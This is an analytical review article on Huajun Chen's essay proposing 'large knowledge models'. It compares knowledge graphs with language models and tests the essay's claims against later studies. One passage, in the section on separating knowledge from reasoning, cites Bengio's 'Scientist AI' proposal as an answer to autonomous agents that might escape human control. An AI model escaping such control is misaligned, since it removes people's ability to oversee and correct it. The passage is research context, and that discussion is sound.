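# Huajun Chen's "Large Knowledge Model: Perspectives and Challenges"

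## The essay, its author and the two kinds of knowledge it compares

*Large Knowledge Model: Perspectives and Challenges* is an essay by Huajun Chen, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. It compares two ways of storing knowledge about the world in a computer. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, and people and programs can read and check each link. Chen (2023) argued that researchers should combine the two because each makes up for weaknesses in the other, and that this work should eventually lead to a "large knowledge model", a system that would handle many forms of knowledge and not only sequences of words.

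The essay is a position paper. Chen reports no new experiments and bases its claims on published studies, so each claim depends on the strength of the study behind it. Chen co-authored 25 of the roughly 110 entries in the revised version's reference list.

### Author and publication history

Chen came to language models from database research. The conference speaker page *Huajun Chen*, on knowledgegraph.tech, lists Chen's specialties as the Semantic Web, grid computing, databases and data mining. The Semantic Web was an effort, well under way by the early 2000s, to publish data on the web in standard formats that programs can interpret, and today's knowledge graphs grew out of it. According to ZJUNLP, the website of Chen's research group, Chen is a full professor, directs a joint centre on knowledge engines with Alibaba and Ant Group, and is the leading founder of OpenKG, an open community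 that shares knowledge graphs, mostly in Chinese, and the software for building them. Chen thus has a long-standing stake in knowledge graphs, one of the two technologies the essay compares, but the group works on both. In June 2023, half a year before the essay, it released KnowLM, an open framework for language models.

Chen posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2023. The journal *Data Intelligence* published the essay on 18 June 2024, and eight days later Chen posted a revised version on arXiv. Quotations below come from the revision unless attributed to the first version.

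The revision keeps the structure of the argument but is much longer. It has thirteen figures where the first version had two, and it cites six papers from 2024, four of them by Chen's own group. It adds a passage on "knowledge soup", an image Chen takes from the knowledge-engineering scholar John Sowa, in which a person's knowledge resembles a constantly changing soup of solid chunks and loose liquid. It also adds discussion of how models store facts internally and of "world models", systems that would learn from perception and action as well as from text. The first version opens its chapter on large knowledge models by calling them the "ultimate goal", which the revision changes to "one possible goal". Both versions still use the stronger phrase in their summaries, so it is hard to tell how much Chen's confidence changed.

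### One fact in two forms

A knowledge graph stores a fact as a triple, a record made of a subject, a relation and an object. The fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland becomes (Dublin, capital of, Ireland). A second triple might be (Ireland, member of, European Union). A program that follows both links can list Dublin among the capitals of EU member states, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the two records that produced it. If one of them is wrong, an editor can correct it without changing the rest.

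Graphs can also carry rules. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by sixteen researchers, mostly at European universities, gives the rule hasParent(x, y) ⇒ hasChild(y, x). This lets a program add a missing triple whenever it finds the matching one. Another rule in the paper, that a parent's birth year must be earlier than the child's, adds no triples but exposes errors, because any pair of records that breaks it must contain a mistake. Missing triples are harder to interpret. Under the usual convention, the "open-world assumption", a program that finds no triple linking Dublin to a twin city may conclude only that the answer is unknown, not that Dublin has no twin city.

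A language model has no record for Dublin. During training, the network processes many sentences in which the words "Dublin", "capital" and "Ireland" occur together. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually came next become more probable. The finished model computes

p(next word | preceding words; θ),

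where θ stands for all the weights together, often many billions of them. If training has gone well, the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" lies close to 1. The fact exists in the model only in this sense. No line spells it out, and the weights that help to produce it also help to produce a great deal else.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights alone. Symbolic knowledge consists of explicit statements or rules. Pan and colleagues add that some parametric knowledge converts easily into symbolic form and some does not. For example, the answer to "Who was the first person on the moon?" fits in a triple, but a model's ability to tell whether a phrase sounds positive or negative can't be converted without losing something. This matters for Chen's whole project because it limits how much of what a language model has learned could ever be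 moved into a store that people can inspect.

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent but false sentence, such as "The capital of Ireland is Cork." It also hallucinates when it summarises an article about Irish rivers and adds that Dublin is the capital, if the article never mentions this, because the added statement is true but unsupported by the source. In the first version of the essay, Chen explained hallucination as output that comes from a mixture of implicit parameters and not from explicit textual evidence. Taken literally, that would make every answer a model gives without a source text a hallucination, including the correct answer "Dublin". But the explanation does show that Chen attributes the problem to models producing true and false answers by the same process, which leaves readers unable to distinguish them from the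 output alone.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the most common remedy. Before the model answers, a separate program searches an outside store, fetches a relevant passage or triple and adds it to the model's input. If a user asks for the capital of Ireland, the program can fetch (Dublin, capital of, Ireland), and the model can answer from that. A user can check the passage, and an operator can update the store without retraining the model. However, the search may fetch the wrong passage, and the store itself may be wrong. The essay recommends a broader separation between the store of knowledge and the model that uses it, and in the revision Chen treats retrieval as an early form of this separation.

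### How Chen compares graphs and language models

The essay's comparison is qualitative. Chen describes knowledge graphs as accurate, traceable to their sources and readable by people. But they are hard to scale, because a person or program has to supply every triple, and they extrapolate poorly, because they can't answer questions that fall outside their stored facts and rules. Language models, in Chen's account, cover far more knowledge and can handle wordings and tasks that nobody prepared them for, but they are expensive to train, opaque, prone to hallucination and weak at deep logical reasoning. The criticism of their reasoning describes the models of 2023 and early 2024, and is now the most outdated of the four.

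These strengths and weaknesses are linked. A graph can be checked because it records each fact separately and explicitly, but this also makes it laborious to extend. Training compresses a vast body of text into one shared set of weights, which is why a language model covers so much and why nobody can trace a given answer to its source. A combined system would have to keep the two kinds of storage distinct to provide both benefits.

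Chen proposes that the system reason over the graph when a question needs a definitive and reliable answer, and use the language model's "coarse-grained reasoning" when the graph lacks the necessary facts. The graph would answer the question about Dublin, while the model would suggest likely reasons why a small Irish town lost its railway.

Pan and colleagues describe the contrast as a measurable trade-off between precision, the share of a system's statements that are true, and recall, the share of the relevant true facts that it produces. Graphs do well on precision. The builders of YAGO, a large public graph, put its accuracy above 95%, and Google wanted 99% before it would use an automatically built graph in its products. Google's research project Knowledge Vault fell short of that, which is partly why the company never put it into production.

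The two papers disagree about how accurate knowledge graphs are. In the first version of the essay, Chen wrote that most of the information in most knowledge graphs has been manually reviewed, and concluded that graphs could serve as a standard for correcting language models. Pan and colleagues had written four months earlier that existing graphs mostly come from large automatic extraction pipelines, which they call "notoriously brittle" and liable to introduce errors and inconsistencies. They also point out that the people who design a graph's categories build their own opinions into it. Both descriptions fit some graphs. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions that Chen mentions, was built through long manual work, but many general-purpose graphs were not. Chen's claim is therefore too broad, and each graph has to be shown to be suitable for correcting a language model.

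### The three steps

From this comparison Chen derives a programme in three steps.

Developers can add structured knowledge to a language model at almost any stage. They can put it in the training text, in the example instructions that teach the model to follow requests, or in the prompt, or they can edit a chosen fact after training. For instance, a developer might link the word "Dublin" in a training sentence to its entry in a knowledge graph, which adds the city's known connections to the sentence. Chen gives an example from biology, in which researchers added a network of known protein interactions to the training of a model that otherwise used only each protein's sequence.

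Chen uses "knowledge" broadly in this step. In the first version, it includes standard terminology, graphs and text that sets out reasoning step by step. Elsewhere in the essay, computer code plays a similar part. A study in which code or written-out reasoning improves a model therefore supports the claim that structure helps, but it is not direct evidence for knowledge graphs.

In the second step, language models in turn improve knowledge bases. A model can act as a builder, processing a news article and outputting triples such as (Dublin, capital of, Ireland). It can also act as what Chen calls a controller, translating "What is the capital of Ireland?" into SPARQL, a formal language for querying graphs, so that users need not learn it. Finally, it can suggest links that the graph lacks. This step is in some tension with the programme's own premises. Graphs are a useful check on language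 models because they are accurate, but a model that writes new triples can write its hallucinations into the graph. Chen concedes in the first version that generated content may introduce incorrect knowledge. The remedy would presumably be human review, but that is slow and costly, and the high cost of building graphs by hand is one of the reasons for using a language model.

The third step is the large knowledge model, which keeps world knowledge in a store that people can verify and maintain separately from the part that handles language and reasoning.

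The essay's three "steps" do not obviously form a sequence. A laboratory can train a model on graph data without using a model to build graphs, or the reverse. Success at both would not produce the third, which needs a different design, not only better versions of existing systems. The first two steps seem more fairly read as surveys of active fields, and the third as a proposal.

### Pan and colleagues, and the OpenKG workshop

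The paper by Pan and colleagues is a useful comparison because it covers nearly the same ground without the third step. They posted it in August 2023, and a journal published the final version on 19 December, two weeks after Chen's first version appeared. They also review how graphs and language models can help each other, but their conclusion is more modest. They expect explicit knowledge to come first in some uses, with language models helping to build larger and better graphs. In others, they expect parametric knowledge to come first, with graphs used to ground and verify what the model generates. They state that these two visions are not alternatives and that neither builds on the other, and they expect both kinds of use to persist side by side.

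So the surveyed evidence does not by itself lead to a large knowledge model. Another group reviewed much of the same work in the same year and saw no need for a single goal. Agreement between the two papers counts for somewhat less than it would between unconnected authors, because Wen Zhang, one of Pan's co-authors, belongs to Chen's research group, and Chen and Jeff Z. Pan have written surveys together.

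Chen's programme gained an institutional outlet on 3 August 2024, when OpenKG held its first international workshop alongside IJCAI, one of the main international conferences on artificial intelligence, on Jeju Island, South Korea. The call for papers, OpenKG's *LKM2024* (2024), lists Chen as one of three steering committee members. In it, the organisers promise to invite selected authors to submit extended papers to *Data Intelligence*, the journal that had published Chen's essay. Chen was also one of the six editors of the workshop's proceedings, Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *Proceedings of the First International OpenKG Workshop* (2024).

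The call reuses the essay's language, in places word for word. It repeats the sentence about natural languages encoding knowledge merely "through sequences of words" and the comparison of costly, wide-ranging language models with accurate graphs that are hard to scale. Chen had advocated the "creation" of large knowledge models, while OpenKG (2024) advocates "research over" them and renames them "large knowledge-enhanced models", keeping the abbreviation LKM.

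The new name is less ambitious, because a knowledge-enhanced model can be an ordinary language model with a graph attached. That is Chen's first step, and such models already existed in 2024. The list of topics is consistent with this reading. Nearly all of its twenty entries, including retrieval from graphs, knowledge editing, knowledge extraction and hallucination detection, belong to the first two steps. An entry on combining language models and graphs "for world models" comes nearest to the third, and none is about a store of knowledge separate from the language model. The organisers may just have wanted a title broad enough to attract submissions, but readers who see the abbreviation in later work may need to check which of the two names it stands for.

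## The argument that a language model's own knowledge is not enough

Chen's case for combining language models with symbolic knowledge rests on four claims, which the essay makes in different places:

1. Richer representations, such as taxonomies and logical rules, support more exact reasoning but are hard to collect at scale.
2. Plain text exists in vast amounts but loses precision.
3. Adding structure to a model's training data or prompts improves its reasoning.
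4. Facts held only in a model's weights are unreliable and hard to check.

The claims about reasoning and the claim about facts are independent. A model that reasoned perfectly would still give wrong answers if it started from false facts. Evidence that models now reason well therefore weakens only the claims about reasoning.

### Precision against scale

The sentence "The Irish government met in Dublin" suggests that Dublin is Ireland's capital, but the triple (Dublin, capital of, Ireland) states it explicitly. A rule such as "a country's government sits in its capital" covers more, because a program can apply it to every country. But the rule fails for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam and whose government sits in The Hague, so whoever writes the rule has to find the exceptions. Text doesn't require this work, because people have already written it for other purposes.

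Chen sees the same trade-off in prompts. Developers moved from plain instructions to "chain-of-thought" prompts, which lay out reasoning step by step, then to prompts that arrange it as a tree or graph, and sometimes to logical rules. More expressive prompts give a model more to reason with, but they take more effort to write.

Later work supports the claim that rules add exactness. Some relations, such as marriage, hold in both directions, and a single rule in a graph guarantees this. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) searched facts drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for pairs where the model had stated the relation in only one direction. When asked for the missing direction, the model answered correctly 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time and answered wrongly the rest of the time. The test covered only pairs the model had already left incomplete, so it doesn't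 show how common the problem is.

The claim that explicit knowledge is hard to collect has weakened. The audited facts come from *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), a knowledge graph. Its builders prompted GPT-4.1 for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for triples about the entities in its answers, and so on for ten layers. This produced 100 million triples for $14,136 in fees. Only about three quarters of a sample were correct, so the main expense is now checking triples rather than writing them.

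### Whether more structure means better reasoning

The essay's most detailed evidence that structure helps reasoning is a study Chen co-authored on computer code. In *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing short programs, which a separate interpreter ran to get the answer. They wanted to know how complex the example programs should be.

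They gave each program a complexity score,

score = σ(S) × σ(D × V),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. S averages three standardised measures of the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest: the number of nodes, the variety of node types and the depth. D, the difficulty, equals (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂), where n₁ counts the distinct operators, N₂ all the operands and n₂ the distinct operands. V equals E − N + 2, where E and N count the edges and nodes in a chart of the routes the program can take. The line "total = 3 * 4 + 5" has three distinct operators and four operands, each used once, so D is 1.5. It allows only one route, so V is 1. Adding a simple "if" condition raises V to 2.

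Bi and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate about 61,000 problems with program solutions, and sorted them into low, medium and high complexity. They trained versions of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, on 1,700 examples from each group and tested them on four sets of mathematics word problems. Medium complexity worked best. The models learned little from very simple programs, and very complex ones tended to reduce their accuracy. For the largest version, with 65 billion weights, the choice of group made very little difference.

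The essay misreports this result. According to Chen, programs with higher structure or logic scores improve reasoning more, but the study found that this holds only up to a certain level. The essay also describes the programs as prompts, although the main comparison used them as training data.

Even the finding about medium complexity needs some caution. The most complex programs usually solved the hardest problems, but the test problems were fairly easy, so programs of medium complexity may have worked best because they resembled the ones the test required. If the differences fade as models grow, the finding may also matter little for current systems, some of which have more than a trillion weights.

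Bi and colleagues also used the smallest LLaMA model to compare 1,700 program solutions with solutions written in words. The programs did better on all four collections. The researchers give two reasons: code contains more logical structure, and an interpreter can execute it. The second reason could explain much of the gain, since a small model that writes a correct formula no longer has to do the arithmetic. The result is good evidence for attaching a symbolic tool to a language model, but weaker evidence that structured data improves the model's own reasoning.

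The evidence for graphs is weaker. In the first version of the essay, Chen describes KG2Code, a project that rewrote graph facts as program code to study their effect on common-sense reasoning. The improvement was clearest in extracting facts from text, a different task. In the revision, Chen concedes that models given graph data in a prompt often predict missing links worse than TransE, a much older and smaller method that represents entities and relations as vectors, or lists of numbers. Chen proposes training models on graph data so that they learn to use its structure.

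### Three places to add a graph fact

Chen distinguishes three places where graph facts can enter a model: the input text, the internal vectors and the training objective. The sentence "Tim Cook is currently visiting Beijing now," from Weijie Liu and colleagues' *K-BERT* (2019), a system the essay cites, illustrates all three.

K-BERT inserts facts from a knowledge graph into the input text. Given "Tim Cook is currently visiting Beijing now", it finds "Tim Cook" and "Beijing" in the graph and adds facts beside them, producing roughly "Tim Cook CEO Apple is currently visiting Beijing capital China now". A mask stops the added words from affecting unrelated parts of the sentence, so "Apple" affects how the model processes "Tim Cook" but not how it processes "Beijing". Operators can edit the graph or swap it for another, such as a medical one for patient records, without retraining the model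 from scratch. However, the added facts make the input longer and may distract the model if they are irrelevant or about a different Tim Cook.

A developer can instead add information from the graph to the model's internal vectors. A separate program turns each graph entity into a vector that reflects its links, and an extra layer in the network mixes the vector for Tim Cook with the model's own vectors for his name. This leaves the sentence unchanged but requires changes to the network. The two sets of vectors may not match well because they come from different training processes, and new entities need new vectors. Developers who can access a model only through a company's online service can't use this method.

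The third option is to change what the model has to predict during training. A developer might hide "Beijing" and train the model to restore it, or train it to complete (Tim Cook, CEO of, ?) alongside ordinary sentences. The model then needs no graph when it answers. But training is expensive, and it stores the fact in the weights, where nobody can inspect it or easily replace it when a company changes its chief executive. This fits awkwardly with an argument that starts from the unreliability of facts in the weights. Correcting such facts after training is a separate research field, in which Chen's group is active.

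### Retrieval over a knowledge graph

Basic retrieval-augmented generation splits documents into passages, converts each into a vector, and retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Chen objects that splitting a document breaks its logic, and that vector similarity doesn't capture how entities are connected.

If someone asks "Where was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", a plain search easily finds a passage about the building but may miss the one about Jørn Utzon's childhood, which shares little of the question's wording. In a graph version, a program first extracts entities and triples from every passage and records where each came from. To answer the question, it finds "Sydney Opera House" in the graph, follows the link to Utzon and fetches passages about him as well. Chen also describes a simpler variant, in which a tree of an organisation's departments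 supplies context for questions about any one of them.

Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, tested whether the graph itself improves results. One of their collections held 2,964 Wikipedia paragraphs, from which a model had extracted 36,447 triples. The plain system fetched three passages per question. A second system added to these up to eight triples from the articles the passages came from. A third used the same graph to add up to two further passages instead of triples. The researchers ran each system with four inexpensive language models.

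The study used 50 "bridge" questions, which, like the one about Utzon, require a second article that the question doesn't name. Plain retrieval found both necessary articles for 11 questions. Graph-guided retrieval found both for 23, and accuracy rose with all four models, by 12 to 22 percentage points (17 on average). Adding triples to the prompt changed accuracy by −4 to +6 points, and in most comparisons across the study it made answers less faithful to the supplied evidence.

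Longer input alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the extra passages had little effect on questions that name both things to compare, where plain retrieval usually finds everything. The graph also helped with 50 questions that linked different scientific papers, but this test favours the graph because the researchers built the questions around entities already in it. With only 50 questions in each set, the exact size of the gains is uncertain, though the contrast between the two uses of the graph is clear.

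The graph thus helped with finding text but was of little use as a set of facts for the model to read. Similarly, *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that LinearRAG, a system that links passages through shared entities without recording how the entities are related, outperformed conventional retrieval. A link between "Dublin" and "Ireland" may be enough to find the right passage, even if the graph doesn't record that Dublin is the capital. These results support graph-based retrieval more than they support curated knowledge graphs.

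### How reliable the facts in the weights are

Chen reports that when ChatGPT generated a knowledge graph from the knowledge in its weights, about 70–80% of it was correct for common topics and less than 20% for rare ones. When it extracted facts from text that the user supplied, its accuracy could exceed 90%. Such a gap would be a strong reason to give models outside text.

The essay cites an evaluation by Chen's own group in *LLMs for Knowledge Graph Construction and Reasoning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), but none of the three figures appears there. They may come from unpublished tests, but the essay gives no sample size or method, so readers can't check them.

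The extraction results that Zhu and colleagues did publish look very different. They used 20 examples from each of three collections and measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). F1 is shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Chinese sentences (DuIE2.0) | General English (Re-TACRED) | Scientific abstracts (SciERC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no worked example | 10.3 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
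| ChatGPT, one worked example | 25.9 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4, no worked example | 31.0 | 15.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4, one worked example | 41.9 | 22.5 | 9.1 |
| Best specialised model | 69.4 | 91.4 | 53.2 |

Only a specialised model scored above 90 on extraction. F1 isn't the same as accuracy, and the researchers note that the reference answers may omit correct triples, so these scores could understate ChatGPT's ability. But they don't support a figure of over 90%.

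The essay's test with invented entities comes from the same paper. It tested whether models extract facts by understanding the text or by recalling facts from training. The researchers replaced the names and relations in existing sentences with made-up words, some from a *New York Times* contest for students and some from random letters. One triple was (Schoolnogo, decidiaster, Reptance). They showed each model two examples of a relation and then tested it on a new sentence, for ten sentences in all. GPT-4 extracted 80% of the triples and ChatGPT 27%. The essay mistakenly credits ChatGPT, rather than GPT-4, with a high degree of accuracy on this test. Ten sentences is a very small sample, but GPT-4's result suggests that a model can extract facts it could not have memorised.

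Newer measurements agree with the essay on common topics but not on rare ones. In *GPTKB v1.5*, the graph drawn from GPT-4.1, people judged 75% of 100 sampled triples correct, which is in the middle of Chen's range. In its successor, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which has 38 million triples, people judged 94.5% of a sample true and 2% false. Better memory may not be the only reason for the higher score, because the newer graph also attaches a description to each entity. When an automated judge worked without the descriptions, the share it rated true fell to 80%.

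*LLMpedia* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with well-known subjects and moving outwards to more obscure ones. The share of statements that the researchers could confirm fell from 94% near the starting point to 56% six steps away. The share they could neither confirm nor refute rose from 4% to 43%, largely because Wikipedia covered fewer of the subjects. The share they could show to be false stayed below 2% throughout.

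According to *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), accuracy depends strongly on how well known an entity is, with roughly a twofold gap between common and rare entities for the Llama and Qwen models it tested. GPT-5 did best at every level of popularity. The audit of GPT-4.1, by contrast, found no decline towards rare subjects. This may be because GPT-4.1 was describing entities it had brought up itself, while the RiDiC researchers picked theirs by popularity, including some that a model might have learned little about.

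In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about rarely documented facts on which sources disagree. The models had no access to documents. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The best model gave both accounts, with no errors, on 52.4% of questions. The three strongest models failed completely on 2–3%, while one of the smallest failed on 81%. A model that gives one date isn't necessarily wrong, since the other source may be mistaken, but a reader who sees only that date can't tell that the sources disagree. A knowledge graph can store both dates with the source of each.

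So the essay's figure of under 20% for rare topics is a poor guide to the best current models, but its complaint that models' facts are hard to check has held up better. Knowledge graphs only partly solve this problem. Just 43% of the subjects in *GPTKB v1.5* appear in Wikidata, one of the largest public knowledge graphs, so a program that relied on Wikidata could not check facts about the rest.

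### The objection from AI mathematics

Recent AI mathematics shows that Chen's complaint about weak logical reasoning is out of date. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system proved that, according to these equations, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents, all running on one internal model, found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI then ran the proof through Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

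This removes one reason for adding symbolic knowledge to language models, but the agents did not work from their weights alone. They could read a stored copy of the internet and run code, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That fits Chen's broader conclusion that models do better with outside knowledge and tools, though OpenAI's account does not mention a knowledge graph.

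The order of events also matters for Chen's claim about richer representations, because the agents found the proof before it was formalized. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean's formal language and checking it, so the formal version only verified the reasoning afterwards. Producing it also took little effort compared with the expert labour Chen had in mind, which further weakens the claim that expressive representations are hard to produce at scale.

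But success in mathematics doesn't carry over directly to facts about the world. Lean can check a proof because everything the proof needs follows from definitions and axioms. A program can't logically derive that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and can confirm it only by consulting a trusted source. Checking such facts is still slow. *GPTKB 2.0* describes a full check of its 38 million triples as infeasible, and people checked a sample of 200.

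## What a large knowledge model would be

Near the end of the essay, Chen defines a large knowledge model by five criteria, the "five-'A' principle", and suggests a way to meet each one.

| Criterion | What would meet it | Suggested means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented pretraining | Training uses varied knowledge structures, and the model stores knowledge much as the human mind does | Links within and between training examples, and more logic in prompts | Inspect the training data; no agreed test exists for the resemblance to a mind |
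| Authentic knowledge | The system avoids hallucination, and people can verify what it knows | A knowledge store separate from the language model | Check a sample of answers and stored facts |
| Accountable reasoning | People can follow how the system reached an answer | Symbolic reasoning over an outside store, combined with a language model's reasoning | Check whether the cited records support the answer |
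| Abundant coverage | The system covers general and specialist knowledge | Communities of AI agents that share private and open knowledge | Ask a fixed list of questions |
| Alignment with knowledge | The system closely follows human values and ethics | Ethics knowledge bases that serve as training targets | The essay offers none |

Chen sets no thresholds, so the criteria are more useful as research directions than as a way to tell a large knowledge model from other systems. Researchers could measure authentic knowledge and coverage today. Accountable reasoning is only partly measurable, because a language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Augmented pretraining is mostly a method, which a developer could use without improving the model. Chen names alignment with knowledge as a goal but goes no further.

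Other researchers use "large knowledge model" for different things. Lee and Su (2024), in *A unified industrial large knowledge model framework in Industry 4.0*, apply it to models with specialist knowledge of manufacturing. The physicist Kun Chen (2026), in *从大语言模型到大知识模型* ("From large language models to large knowledge models"), means a network of about a billion scientific claims, each with a source, a confidence level and a chain of reasoning, for AI agents to search.

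### Coverage through private models

Huajun Chen gave more detail on coverage in a talk five weeks after posting the essay. The slides, titled *AI大模型与Solid 的可能结合* ("Possible combinations of large AI models and Solid") (Chen, 2024), are on the World Wide Web Consortium's website. Solid, a project led by web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, keeps each person's data in a "Pod" that the person controls, and applications must request access.

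In the simpler of Chen's two designs, a central model trains only on public data and retrieves private data from a Pod when a question requires it. Chen points out that the private data still reaches the central model. The other design adds a private model for each user, which stays in the Pod, acts as the user's agent and works with the public model. Chen notes that private information could still leak when the two models exchange messages.

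Private models may also make the second criterion harder to meet. Outsiders can't verify knowledge that only its owner can see, so private models could widen a system's coverage but make it harder to check.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Chen describes two routes to a large knowledge model. The first, separating stored knowledge from the component that reasons, comes from a 2023 blog post by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the doctoral student Edward Hu. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, describe reasoning as knowledge plus inference. A "world model" holds the knowledge, and an "inference machine" looks for the most probable answers under

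P(solution | query, knowledge).

In today's language models a single network does both jobs, but Bengio and Hu argue that the jobs need networks of different sizes. In the board game Go, for example, the world model contains only a few rules, and it should stay compact so that it captures those rules and not incidental details of particular games. But playing well takes a very large network, because there are too many possible games to search. Training that network needn't require more real data, since the world model can generate unlimited practice questions.

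Chen reverses the sizes in Bengio's post, so that the knowledge model is "likely very *large*" and the language model that reasons can be smaller than today's. Chen also says Bengio wants to separate knowledge from reasoning so that people can verify and maintain the stored knowledge. That reason isn't in the post, which aims for more reliable reasoning and better performance in new situations.

The disagreement about size comes partly from two meanings of "world model". In the usual sense, which Quanta Magazine describes, it is a representation of the environment that an AI system can use to evaluate decisions before acting. Such a model can be compact if a few rules cover many cases. Chen means a store of world knowledge, which includes facts like Dublin being the capital of Ireland. No rule generates such facts, so the store grows with each one added.

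There is some evidence that the reasoning component could be small. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong results on two established mathematics benchmarks for a compact model trained with much less emphasis on memorising facts. It proposes combining such a model with an outside store but does not yet do so.

Bengio later made the separation part of a safety proposal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, outline a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They see it as a safer alternative to autonomous agents, which might escape human control. Its world model would propose competing theories and give each a weight:

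weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits).

Short theories that explain the data well get the most weight. The inference machine then takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that an action will certainly cause harm while the other predicts none. The system would give a 50% chance of harm, where an ordinary network might settle on one theory and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

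Scientist AI thus differs from a large knowledge model. It keeps the compact world model from the earlier post and would hold uncertain theories, whereas Chen wants a store of verified knowledge. It is also still a research plan. When Bengio and colleagues wrote about it, researchers had tried the learning methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

### An experiment with an outside database

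In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built something close to Chen's first route on a small scale. They wanted a language model to keep general knowledge in its weights, such as the fact that everyone is born somewhere, and to look up specifics, such as Napoleon's birthplace.

They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They filtered the results and used them to train a smaller model, which marked up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens (words or word fragments). This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a training text with a lookup before each marked fact. For example, the text contains a query for Napoleon's birthplace and the answer from the database before the word "Ajaccio".

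The researchers then trained new models on this text. Training normally minimises a "loss", which rises whenever the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens; θ), over all tokens except looked-up values.

Training therefore did not reward the model for memorising "Ajaccio" as the answer to the query, but it taught the model when to issue a query and how to use the result. In the finished system, a program searches for the closest match to each query and inserts the value into the text.

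This might help a small model because its weights have limited room for facts. According to *KARLA* (2026), language models can store only about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the largest model in the experiment, with 382 million weights, could hold roughly 764 million bits. Even if it stored nothing but the triples, it would have about 14 bits for each, slightly fewer than the 15 or so needed to identify one day in a century.

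In one test, the models wrote short biographies, and the score was the share of statements that a trusted source supported. In the other, they completed statements that were missing a fact, and an answer counted as correct if the right word was among the first five they produced.

| Model | Biographies (%) | Missing facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million weights, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
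| 382 million weights, with database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With the database, the model came close to one 18 times its size and did about as well as the ordinary version on general language tests. The gain on missing facts is less certain, because the database added only 0.1 points at this size on a stricter measure that required the first token to be right. The separation was also incomplete, since the model still supplied 38.5% of the missing facts without the database, by recalling or guessing them.

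The strongest result for Chen's argument comes from a test of maintenance, in which the researchers made a model "forget" 5% of the material about 200 invented authors by deleting the matching database entries. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned that material, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. The best competing method, which retrained the weights, reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

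Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary retrieval, using models with 355 million weights. The database scored higher on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but lower on missing facts (58.7% against 75.8%). The baseline scores in this comparison match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training data. If the retrieval system used that model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

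The database makes facts checkable, but models extracted its triples automatically, so a fact's presence there doesn't mean anyone has checked it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the database or in the matching can lead to wrong answers, but they add that these errors are easy to trace because a user can see which entry the model retrieved.

The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports that the 382-million-weight model answered 25.6% of the questions in PopQA, a collection of questions about single facts. On four collections whose questions require several facts, it scored between 0% and 1.1%. An ordinary model of similar size with retrieval scored under 2% on three of those four, so the model's small size probably explains much of its weakness.

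A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), replaces the text queries with vectors. A version with 360 million weights performs about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the larger models were presumably answering from memory. In *Search From the Start*, however, Co-LMLM scores only 3.5–11.4% on the questions that need several facts. These systems show that a small model can look facts up, but not yet that it can combine them well, which Chen's smaller language model would have to do.

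### Memories that people cannot read

Several recent systems separate memory from reasoning without making the memory easier to inspect. The most prominent is Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) reports that an ordinary model can use six layers of computation to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. Engram instead converts the last two or three tokens into an address and fetches vectors from a large table. A gate compares these vectors with the context and reduces their influence if they don't fit.

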